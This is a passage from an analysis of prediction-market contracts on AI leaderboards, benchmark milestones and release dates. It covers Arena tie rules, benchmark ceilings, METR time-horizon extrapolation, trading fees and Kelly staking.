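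### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that private testing biases the scores. Suppose a lab submits ten equally good variants of a model. Some will score higher than others by luck, and if the lab releases the one that did best, that variant's published score will probably be too high. The study found that one provider had tested 27 private variants before a release. In the study's simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points.

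*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published by LMArena (now Arena), objected that the 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. It also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping labs find their best model is good.

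Arena's estimate is about the right size if the variants differ only by luck. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the highest score among ten equally good variants will on average be 1.5 standard errors, or about 10 points, too high. A 100-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65, so voters would have to really like some variants more than others. But Arena's reply didn't fully deal with the complaint. Arena had earlier said on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a lab releases. That response disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who thought it skipped over the paper's point that a lab can still choose which variant to release by looking at the scores.

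Whether a score will last matters more to a trader than whether the lab deserves it. A lucky 10-point boost is enough to put the wrong model first, and it should fade over the following weeks. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after release. If a new leader has that label and leads by only a few points, its score is more likely to fall than you would expect from its confidence interval.

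### What the contracts pay on

The rules have changed repeatedly, and differ between the two exchanges. All the contracts in this table use the ranking with style control off.

| Contract | What decides it | If there is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, end of 2025, by brand | Rank (UB) | Every contract settles No |
| Polymarket, January 2026, by company | Score | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Polymarket, April 2026, by model | Score | Alphabetical order of models |
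| Polymarket, May 2026, by model | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| Polymarket, December 2026, by company | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| Kalshi, December 2026, by model | Rank (UB) | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release |

Polymarket's change from score to rank made little difference except in near-ties. The model with the highest score always ranks first, because no other model's interval can be entirely above its own. Arena displays scores as whole numbers, and the April rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17* apparently broke ties on the displayed score alphabetically, so "claude-opus-4-6" would have beaten "claude-opus-4-6-thinking".

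That could be worth a lot in a close race. If two models are equally likely to finish ahead, and the final gap between them has a standard deviation of 2 points, their displayed scores will match about 20% of the time. The model that comes first in the alphabet wins every tie and half of the other cases, so its contract is worth 60 cents instead of 50. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8* shows that this advantage had gone by the following month, when Polymarket began using unrounded scores.

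Kalshi's old tie rule was harsher. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* quotes the rule that if two models tied under Rank (UB), everyone holding Yes would lose. A model leading by 5 points with intervals of ± 6 would have been tied. Yet the prices on the page were 88 cents for Gemini, 9 for ChatGPT and 5 for Grok, a total of $1.02, which implies no chance of a tie. Some of that total may be the spread, but it suggests that traders considered only who would lead and ignored the tie rule. The current terms, in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, break ties by score.

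#### Why Google won on one exchange in October

In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, ending Anthropic's run of eight monthly wins. On Kalshi, where contracts name individual models, all three listed models lost because the winning Google model wasn't among them. The winner was probably Gemini 4 Argon, which joined the text board on 30 September, perhaps after Kalshi drew up its list.

None of Kalshi's listed models won in July or September either. A trader could try to profit from this without knowing anything about AI. If the Yes prices of three listed models add up to 95 cents, buying No on all three costs about $2.05. The trader gets back $2 if one of the models wins and $3 if none does. With a 25% chance that none wins, the average return is $2.25, a profit of 20 cents before fees. No listed model won in three of the four months, which suggests that the chance may be higher than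 25%, but four months is a very short record.

Even an expert who is certain which model will lead may have to guess which of its settings will win. In August 2026 Polymarket ran a small contract, *Best AI model on August 31*, that listed two settings of Claude Opus 5 separately. The settings, "high" and "max", differ in how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Traders gave "high" a 53% chance and "max" 45%. Kalshi's August contract paid out on "max".

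The time of the check can also matter. For December, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st and Polymarket at noon, so an update between those times could give them different winners. Someone who buys opposite sides on the two exchanges, expecting a guaranteed profit, could lose both bets.

### A worked price

Suppose a model leads by 5 points, the runner-up belongs to another company, each score has an interval of ±6 points, and ten days are left. The leader can lose first place either because new votes reverse the order or because a rival releases a better model.

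#### The risk from new votes

A 95% confidence interval of ±6 points means a standard error of 6/1.96, or 3.06 points. The standard error of the gap between two such scores is √2 times as large, or 4.33 points. A 5-point lead is 1.15 standard errors, so there is about a 12% chance that voters really prefer the runner-up.

It would be a mistake to use that 12% as the chance of losing. The contract pays on the scores in ten days' time, and those scores will still include all the old votes that put the leader ahead. If each model has *n* votes now and gets *m* more, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of:

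4.33 × √(*m*/(*n* + *m*))

An interval of ± 6 implies about 12,500 votes so far. We can estimate *m* from the growth in votes between the November boards. The total on the text board of Arena (2026) grew by about 50,000 votes in the four days to 22 November, or about 12,600 a day. If a leading model takes part in 4% of comparisons, it gets about 500 votes a day, or 5,000 in ten days.

| New votes for each model | Standard deviation of the change in the gap | Chance that the order reverses |
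|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1.3 points | Under 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 2.3 points | 1.5% |
| 12,500 | 3.1 points | 5% |
| Unlimited | 4.3 points | 12% |

Carbon's lead over Argon on the real board grew from 5 points to 7 in those four days. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points for that period if both models had similar numbers of votes.

The calculation assumes that Arena's method and voters stay the same. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new source, with longer conversations and more coding questions, and warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of the same kind. A new leader's score may also fall as the luck from private testing fades. Raising the risk from 1.5% to 4% to allow for these possibilities seems reasonable for an established leader, but may not be enough for one marked "preliminary".

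#### The risk from new models

In DeFi Rate's list of monthly winners from August 2025 to October 2026, the top company changed from one month to the next only twice in 14 chances. Anthropic overtook Google in February 2026, and Google retook the lead in October.

The top model changed at least five times. The March change happened without a new release. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking overtook the version without it, and both had been on the leaderboard since early February. The other four changes seem to have followed the release of new models. There could have been a sixth, because DeFi Rate doesn't name the winner in months when every Kalshi contract lost. Four to six changes in 14 months gives a 9% to 13% chance of a change in any ten days, so 10% is a fair starting point. The same calculation gives about 5% for a change of company.

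#### Putting the two together

The leader has to survive both risks. If they are independent, a contract on the leading model is worth:

(1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.864, or about 86 cents

Using 12% for the first risk would have given 79 cents, 7 cents too low. The fair price also depends on the kind of contract.

| Contract | Risk from votes | Risk from new models | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
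| The leading model | 4% | 10% | 86 cents |
| The leader's company | 4% | 5% | 91 cents |
| The leader's company, if it also owns a close second | Near zero | 5% | 95 cents |

Technical knowledge matters most for estimating the 10% chance that a new rival model takes first place. A trader can split this into the chance that a rival releases a major model in time, the chance that the model reaches the leaderboard before the check, and the chance that it then takes first place. With made-up but plausible figures of 40%, 70% and 35%, the product is 9.8%. If someone who has tried an early version of the rival model correctly raises the last figure to 60%, the product rises to 16.8%. The fair value of a contract on the leading model then falls to 80 cents, so the knowledge is worth 6 cents per contract.

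Knowing how Arena works can be worth more. If a trader correctly concludes that no new release can collect enough votes before the check, they can ignore the risk from new models and value the contract at 96 cents, 10 cents more than before.

These estimates are useful only if other traders haven't made them too. On 24 November 2026, Google had the top three models with style control off, so the main risk to its Polymarket contract was a new model from another company. The leading company had changed twice in 14 months, which implies a risk of about 2.8% over the remaining six days and a fair price of 97.2 cents. The market's probability was 97.25%. The close match is partly luck, since two changes are too few for a precise estimate, but a trader who did this work would have found nothing worth buying.

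### What Foster McCoy knew

McCoy made his $10,000 profit on Gemini in early August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The new model entered the text board in first place on 7 August. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* and *Worth Knowing*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, both reported the ranking. Many people bet on OpenAI as a result.

Raab doesn't say how other traders misread the ranking, but style control is the most likely explanation. GPT-5's first place was probably in the default ranking, which adjusted for style. But the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August* show that Polymarket's contract used scores with style control off, and Kalshi's year-end contract did the same. In late August PYMNTS found Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead of GPT-5. It also quoted a Kalshi user who had seen the models tied earlier that month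 and couldn't understand why their prices were so far apart.

The size of McCoy's profit shows how wrong the price was. If he turned his $4,500 stake into $14,500, the price more than tripled. Since a contract can't sell for more than $1, he must have paid 31 cents or less on average. Gemini won the August contracts on both exchanges, so he would have made money even if he had held his contracts until they settled.

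McCoy's edge seems to have come from knowing the rules. Someone who had never used either model could have made his trade after reading the rules and switching off style control. Knowing a lot about AI models could even have hurt, because GPT-5 was ahead of its competitors on many tests, if only by a few points, and an expert who trusted those results without checking the contract would have bet on OpenAI.

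Holding Gemini until 31 August would have taken more technical judgment. GPT-5 was new, its score was still uncertain, and three weeks of votes could have changed the ranking. A trader would have had to estimate whether GPT-5's score was likely to rise or fall, and whether another lab was about to release a better model. McCoy avoided most of those questions by selling within hours.

The same mistake is harder to make now. By August 2026 Polymarket's rules linked directly to the ranking without style control, and Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) put "Remove Style Controls" in the first lines of its description of Kalshi's contract. But the exchanges keep adding details that traders can miss. Polymarket's *Second best AI lab end of October* (2026) used a separate "Lab Rank" column, which ranks companies instead of models. On the 18 November board, Google had the top three models, so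 a trader who looked for the second-best lab in the second row would have picked Google instead of Meta, whose best model was fourth.

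## Which technical knowledge helps with benchmark scores, milestones and release dates?

People who bet on test scores, milestones and launches need to know what models can do, how testers measure it and when labs publish, but they don't have to guess what Arena's voters will like. An engineer may well know more about these things than the average trader. But nearly all of this knowledge is public, so it is worth money only while other traders overlook it or misjudge how much it matters.

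### How the test is built

Mistakes in a benchmark limit how high a score can go. Suppose a maths test's answer key is wrong on 8% of the problems. A model that solves every problem correctly scores only 92%, and to reach 90% it must solve about 98% of the problems that have correct listed answers. Anyone pricing Polymarket's contract on a 90% FrontierMath score needs to estimate the benchmark's error rate as well as the models' ability.

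SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software problems. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of these problems are flawed, which suggests a ceiling of 90% to 95%. When Epoch AI reviewed the 2025 forecasts, the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined. The best score was only 80.9%, which the ceiling doesn't explain and Epoch AI's reviewer found puzzling.

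People often ignore stated limits on benchmark scores. RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, has seven tasks, and the survey's background notes gave an estimated maximum score for each. These maximums average 1.82, yet some people forecast a higher score. Knowledge of such limits takes minutes to acquire and can stay useful for months because so few people look for it.

Contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, raises the model's score without making it more capable. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for all but 50 questions. An engineer who distrusts a score for this reason may be right about the model's ability and still lose a bet, because a contract pays on the published score unless its rules exclude such results.

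Knowing a test well can also make a forecaster overconfident. A reviewer at Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, knew that roughly 25% of its problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level. In May 2025 he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. The best score was 40.7%. He later concluded that the levels were a poor guide to how hard the problems were for models, partly because models could guess some answers from informal arguments.

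### Tools, attempts and compute

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by choosing its tools, instructions, number of attempts and computing time. A lab's headline score may come from a setup that a contract doesn't allow. AI Digest refused to count OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified because it understood the score to be the best of five attempts at each problem. Under its one-attempt rule, the record at the end of 2024 was about 62%. Anyone who started from 71.7% was roughly ten points too high, which may be one reason the forecasts overshot.

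The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether a model's failures are random. If a model had a 50% chance on every task, the best of five attempts would succeed on 97% of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a different pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its limit. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If the rest are coin flips, the one-attempt score is still 50%, but the best-of-five score is:

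1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 66%

A trader who sees a best-of-five score of 66% should then expect about 50% under a one-attempt rule.

Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to run. OpenAI's o4-mini passed the median human expert on five RE-Bench tasks when it had a total of 32 hours. If a contract sets no limit on time or spending, somebody can get an existing model to reach the threshold by paying for longer runs. Labs usually list the number of attempts and the tools used in the notes to a launch announcement, so specialists can find them within hours. Casual traders may see only the headline, but one specialist with enough money can correct the price.

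### Who runs the test and who reports the score

OpenAI's own tests gave o3 about 25% on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests of the same model was about 18.7%. Polymarket's FrontierMath contract relies mainly on Epoch AI, so a lab could announce 92% and the contract might still not pay. A trader who knows the usual gap between a lab's scores and Epoch AI's can trade on it in the days between the lab's announcement and the official result. But the gap varies, and a six-point gap at 25% is a poor guide to the gap near 90%.

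Some tests change while people are betting on them. The maintainers of OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and later revised 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live web pages. Comparing scores from before and after such changes is risky. A contract with a 70% threshold could have settled either way on the 2025 result, depending on whether the exchange used the original score of 66.3% or the corrected 72.6%.

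Checking who else had run a test would have helped most on Cybench, the set of hacking contests. The survey listed 35% as the best score, but AI Digest later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of solving a task would roughly triple, from 35:65 to 62:38. Applying the same increase to 45% gives about 71%. The result was 82%, so starting from 45% would have cut the 20-point error nearly in half.

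Forecasters also went wrong on Cybench by reasoning about incentives. They expected labs to hide high hacking scores. Any one lab might plausibly do that, but a single published score can settle a contract on the best score. If three labs have models above the threshold and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. On SWE-bench Verified, labs had an incentive to achieve and publicize high scores. Anthropic often put the test first in its announcements, and some people's whole job was to raise scores on it. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters were right about those incentives, but their forecast was still seven points too high, so knowing what labs want seems to help less than expected.

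A lab can also remove the measure altogether. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped that category, which left the question without an answer. In spring 2025 AI Digest expected the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks to go unanswered too, because OpenAI had rewritten the scale, but the organisers had resolved it as Yes by the end of the year.

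### Extrapolating a score

A percentage can't rise above 100, so a straight line is a bad forecast for a test that models have half solved. Scores usually follow an S-curve, which is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the ceiling. The simplest version assumes that the odds of success, measured against the ceiling, grow by the same factor in each period. For a score *s* and a ceiling *c*:

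odds = *s* / (*c* − *s*)

Suppose the best score on a test was 40% six months ago and is 60% now. If the ceiling is 95%, the odds have risen from 40/55 to 60/35, a factor of about 2.36. If the odds rise by the same factor again, the score will be 76%.

| Method | Score in 6 months | Score in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | 100% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 77% | 88% |
| S-curve, ceiling 95% | 76% | 86% |
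| S-curve, ceiling 85% | 74% | 80% |

The ceiling barely affects the forecast at first, but after a year it determines whether a contract on a score of 85% is likely or very unlikely to pay out. The choice between a straight line and an S-curve matters sooner. If six-month forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points, the straight line gives a 50% chance of reaching 80% within six months, while the S-curve with a ceiling of 95% gives about 32%.

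The hard part is estimating growth from a few uneven jumps. On FrontierMath, survey forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Forecasters were better at judging how uncertain they were. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of their 80% ranges contained the result, although only about 40% of respondents gave a usable range. For AI revenue, which has no ceiling and less data, 58% of the ranges contained the result.

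### Pricing a 64-hour time horizon

METR gives each model six attempts at each task, fits a curve that links success to how long the task takes skilled people, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, the model's time horizon, has no upper limit, so an S-curve doesn't suit it. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

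Take an invented contract that pays if METR reports a horizon of at least 64 hours within six months. The most recent figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update: a record of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The calculation has three steps:

Doublings needed: log₂(64/27) ≈ 1.25

Doublings expected: 6/3.6 ≈ 1.67

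Margin in standard deviations: (1.67 − 1.25)/0.8 ≈ 0.53

The most likely horizon is 86 hours. A normal distribution puts about 70% of outcomes above the contract's threshold, so the contract is worth about 70 cents.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.8 doublings covers two sources of error. In January METR (2026) said its error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If those are 95% ranges, their standard deviation is about half a doubling. The record also moves in jumps, when a lab releases a strong model and METR has had time to test it. Allowing 0.6 doublings for these jumps gives a total of √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.8.

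The errors could easily be larger. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One cause is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 at the time in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a lot. A standard deviation of 1.1 doublings would lower the chance from 70% to 65%.

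#### If the trend changes

The doubling time matters more than the size of the error.

| Doubling time | Basis | Expected horizon after six months | Chance of at least 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's January estimate of growth since 2024 | 112 hours | 84% |
| 3.6 months | METR's November estimate | 86 hours | 70% |
| 4.8 months | Progress slows by a quarter | 64 hours | 50% |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 49 hours | 31% |

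The argument for a slowdown is about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever worked. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued early in 2026 that the fast trend would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of labs' computing budgets. Growing tenfold in a year means doubling every 3.6 months. METR measured the same pace in November, so the slowdown hadn't yet shown up.

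The case for faster growth comes from METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's index of its models' abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. This matters less to a trader, because most of METR's horizon tasks are easy to check too. But Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with other labs. Catching up doesn't raise the overall record, and some of the acceleration must already be in the 3.6-month figure.

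A trader who assigns a 60% probability to a doubling time of 3.6 months, 25% to 4.8 months and 15% to 7 months gets a combined chance of 59%.

#### If METR changes the ruler

In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If a similar correction reduced the 27-hour record to 21.6 hours, the chance of reaching 64 hours would drop from 70% to 55%, even though no model had changed.

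ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same weakness by allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A contract on a fixed number of hours depends on the horizon, which is less reliable than the doubling time.

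The straight-line trend is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. The early trend may therefore have looked faster than it was, because longer tasks in that range were only slightly harder. Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to a straight line, which gives some support to extrapolating from 27 hours.

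METR might also not publish a comparable figure. It doesn't promise to test every important model, and its list of recent models without a horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a model released just before the deadline may not count. On the previous set of tasks, METR called any reading above 16 hours unreliable. To measure a horizon of 64 hours, it needs tasks that take a skilled person more than eight working days, and it has to pay people to do them.

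Suppose there is an 85% chance that METR publishes a comparable figure, and the contract settles No if it doesn't. The original 70% falls to about 60%, and the 59% from the mixture of trends falls to 50%. These risks also aren't independent, because METR is most likely to run out of suitable tasks if models improve very quickly. A buyer of Yes could therefore lose because the models were too capable for METR to measure.

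#### What an expert could add

Anyone who follows METR can reach 70%. METR itself extrapolated the trend six months ahead when it assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An expert would need a good reason to depart from the trend, such as a forecast of the next model's horizon made before METR publishes its own figure. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If that also holds for the 50% horizon, a model must score about six points above the current record holder to reach 64 hours. A trader could apply the rule on launch day, weeks before METR's result, but other traders can do the same because the rule and the scores are public.

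Experience of using models at work may mislead traders. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while benchmark-based estimates are more than 30 times as long. An engineer who sees models fail at short jobs every day could reasonably think a 64-hour horizon absurd, but the contract would pay out based on results on METR's tasks.

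### Could anyone have foreseen the maths results of 2026?

The most useful technical insight was that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of which attempts worked, and a program such as Lean can provide one by checking a proof line by line. The insight was public by October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had brought major advances where answers are easy to verify. They noted that the best FrontierMath score had risen from about 10% to 25% that year.

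A second insight is that a model that rarely succeeds may still prove an unsolved conjecture if it tries often enough. A benchmark may allow only one attempt per problem, but nobody limits the attempts at a conjecture, and a proof checker can pick out the one that works. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing a proof. Someone who judged AI by its typical answer would have badly underestimated this chance. However, attempts may not be independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the METR tasks near its limit, and if a model lacks an idea that a proof needs, all 3,000 attempts may fail.

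Together, these insights were a good reason to give AI a better chance in mathematics than in fields where success is slow or hard to judge. The difference was still visible in November 2026. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trader could have used these insights to prefer Yes on milestones that a computer can check and No on those that need judgment.

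These insights helped much less with dates. All six open Millennium problems call for proofs, so knowing that proofs are easy to check couldn't help anyone predict which would be solved first, or whether that would happen in 2026 or 2031. A week before OpenAI's researchers announced that their model had solved one, even they didn't expect it to. The Epoch AI reviewer who predicted a FrontierMath score well above 50% in 2025 also expected fast progress in mathematics, but his forecast was too early. Such an insight might justify raising a 10% forecast to 20% or 30%, but a single success can't show which of those figures was right.

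### Signs of a coming release

Labs leave traces of new models before launching them. They test unreleased models under false names on public sites such as Arena, and the names of new models turn up in software code, lists of available models and web pages published too early. In late April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Arena's site, and many users guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that it had been testing a version there under a name similar to "gpt2-chatbot". The users were right that a launch was close, but a bet on either name would have lost.

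Published names can mislead by much more. In March 2024, search engines showed a description of "GPT-4.5 Turbo" that seemed to come from OpenAI's website. The company never released a model with that name, and GPT-4.5 came out almost a year later. Most anonymous test models also never become products. As the previous section mentioned, one lab tested 27 private variants before a single release, so most of them were potential false alarms.

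OpenAI has also signalled a new model more deliberately, by publishing a graph of how well its models, including its next internal one, predict text after the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the internal model was well ahead of GPT-6.2. The graph shows that a stronger model exists, but gives no launch date or product name. It is also an incomplete guide to ability, since it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

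Hobbyists watch for these traces and post screenshots within minutes, so a trader who isn't watching constantly will rarely be first. Knowing how often each kind of trace is a false alarm may be worth more than speed. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of releasing a model by the end of the month, judging by its usual schedule. Suppose also that the model's name turns up in public code before 60% of releases, and in 20% of the months when no release follows. When the name appears, the chance of a release rises to:

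(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 56%

If false alarms are twice as common, the chance is only 39%. If no name appears, the chance is 18% using the first set of figures. Nobody seems to have published real rates, but a trader could estimate them by recording every sighting and whether a launch followed. If excited buyers then push Yes to 80 cents when it is worth 56, No costs about 20 cents and is worth 44. No is worth less if one of those buyers works at the lab and knows the launch date.

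## How much of a better forecast survives costs, small markets and contract wording?

Suppose a trader thinks the invented 64-hour METR contract from the previous section has a 70% chance of paying out, and it trades at around 55 cents. The expected profit is about 15 cents per contract before costs. A trader in a real contract like this would face the same kinds of cost. If the forecast is right, these costs take more than a quarter of the profit. If the true chance is only 60%, the expected profit before costs falls to about 5 cents, and costs take most of it.

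### One trade, from forecast to bank balance

The 55 cents is a midpoint, so nobody can buy at that price immediately. Dubach measured spreads on Polymarket across all subjects from February to August 2026. Each reading covered one side of a contract on one day. The median spread was 3.8 cents, but a quarter of the readings were 1 cent or less and another quarter were 26 cents or more. The trader would pay 57 cents with a 4-cent spread and 68 cents with a 26-cent spread. At 68 cents, fees and lost interest would use up the remaining 2 cents.

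Both exchanges charge takers a fee based on the number of contracts, *C*, and the price in dollars, *P*:

fee = rate × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

Kalshi's general fee rate is 0.07. It rounds the fee up to the next cent and charges no settlement fee. Polymarket's rate on technology contracts is 0.05, up from 0.04 before 20 November 2026. For 100 contracts at 57 cents, the fee is $1.72 on Kalshi and $1.23 on Polymarket.

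The trader's money is then tied up for six months. In a savings account paying 4% a year, about $58 would have earned about $1.17. Kalshi makes up for most of this if the customer keeps a minimum balance. It pays interest on open positions as well as cash, at a variable rate of 3.5% a year. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on a list of political contracts, such as those on the 2028 presidential election, and no contract on the list is about AI.

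| Per 100 contracts, if the true chance is 70% | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Value above the midpoint price | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Half the spread | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Taker fee | −$1.72 | −$1.23 |
| Interest the money could have earned elsewhere | −$1.17 | −$1.16 |
| Interest from the exchange | +$0.99 | none |
| Expected profit | $11.10 | $10.61 |

That is still a good trade, with an average return of 18% or 19% in six months on top of ordinary interest, before tax. But costs hardly change with the trader's accuracy. If the true chance is 60%, the same purchase makes an average of $1.10 on Kalshi and 61 cents on Polymarket, a return of 1% to 2%. If the spread is also 6 cents instead of 4, as on the Gemini 3.5 Pro contract in the first section, the trader makes an average of 11 cents on Kalshi and loses about 40 cents on Polymarket.

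The trade breaks even at a true chance of about 59%, so the 70% forecast can be 11 points too high before the trader loses money on average. The previous section's adjustments use up that margin. Allowing for a possible slowdown in AI progress cut the estimate from 70% to 59%, and allowing for the risk that METR publishes no comparable figure cut it to 50%. At 50%, the trader loses an average of about 9 cents per contract.

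#### Selling early, or waiting for a seller

A trader who expects others to reach the same view can sell before the contract settles. Suppose the midpoint rises to 70 cents within a month. The trader sells at the bid of 68 cents and pays a second fee, which leaves a profit of about 8 cents on Kalshi and 9 on Polymarket. That is 2 or 3 cents less than the expected profit from holding to settlement, but it is certain once the trader sells, and the money is available five months sooner.

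Getting the money back early can be worth more than the interest. If a series of monthly contracts at similar prices each had an expected profit of only 4 cents after costs, a trader who bought 100 every month could expect to make $24 in six months, with about $59 at stake at any time. The six-month contract ties up the same sum to make $11. However, the monthly trader has to top up the money after each loss and find a good bet every month.

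Posting a bid at 53 cents and waiting looks much cheaper than buying at 57. Polymarket doesn't charge makers. Kalshi's *Fees* says only some of its markets do, and InGame gives the maker rate in those markets as 0.0175, a quarter of the taker rate. If the true chance were still 70% when the bid was filled, the expected profit on Polymarket would be about 16 cents.

But whether the bid gets filled depends on the news. Suppose METR is about to publish a result that is equally likely to move the true chance to 80% or 60%. If it moves to 80%, the price jumps and nobody sells at 53 cents. If it moves to 60%, somebody sells the trader a contract worth 60 cents. The trader then makes about 6 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3 cents, when buying at once would have made more than 10. Waiting makes more sense when no news is due. Polymarket also pays makers a rebate, but its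 standard rebates start at $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days, far more than a part-time trader in AI contracts is likely to reach.

#### Cheap contracts cost more to trade

Kalshi's fee in cents is highest at a price of 50 cents, but as a share of the stake it is highest on cheap contracts. It is 3% of the stake at 57 cents, 6.3% at 10 cents and 6.7% at 5 cents. A flat fee can take a much larger share of a cheap contract. InGame (2026) lists Robinhood's charge as 2 cents per contract, which is 40% of the price of a 5-cent contract. Spreads also tend to take a larger share of the stake on cheap contracts. A person who pays 6 cents for a contract whose midpoint is 5 cents loses a sixth of the stake before any fee.

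For anyone buying cheap Yes contracts on AI breakthroughs, these costs come on top of the favourite–longshot bias.

### How much to stake

A trader who finds a good bet must decide how much to stake. Staking everything gives the highest expected profit, but someone who kept doing so with a 30% chance of losing each time would soon lose all their money. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets.

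Let *f* be the share of the trader's money staked at price *q*, and *p* the true chance of winning. A winning bet multiplies the money by 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*, and a losing one multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these two multiples:

*g* = *p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Growth is fastest where the slope of *g* is zero:

*p*(1 − *q*)/(*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)

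Multiplying out and cancelling gives the Kelly fraction:

*f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

With *p* at 0.70 and *q* at 0.55, the Kelly fraction is 0.15/0.45, or one third of the bankroll. The spread, fee and lost interest on Kalshi raise the effective price to about 59 cents, which reduces the fraction to 27%. If the true chance is 60% instead of 70%, the fraction at that price is only 3%.

So the right stake is very sensitive to the forecast. At a price of 55 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 70% and stakes a third of their money on every such bet will slowly go broke if the true chance is 60%, even though each bet makes money on average. The table shows long-run growth per bet at that price, ignoring costs.

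| Share of money staked | True chance 70% | True chance 60% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (Kelly fraction for 70%) | +4.8% | −1.7% | −7.9% |
| One sixth | +3.5% | +0.4% | −2.7% |
| One twelfth | +2.0% | +0.5% | −1.0% |

Staking half of what Kelly's formula recommends gives up about a quarter of the growth when the forecast is right, but turns a loss into a small gain when the forecast is ten points too high. Many people who use the formula therefore stake only half the recommended amount, or less.

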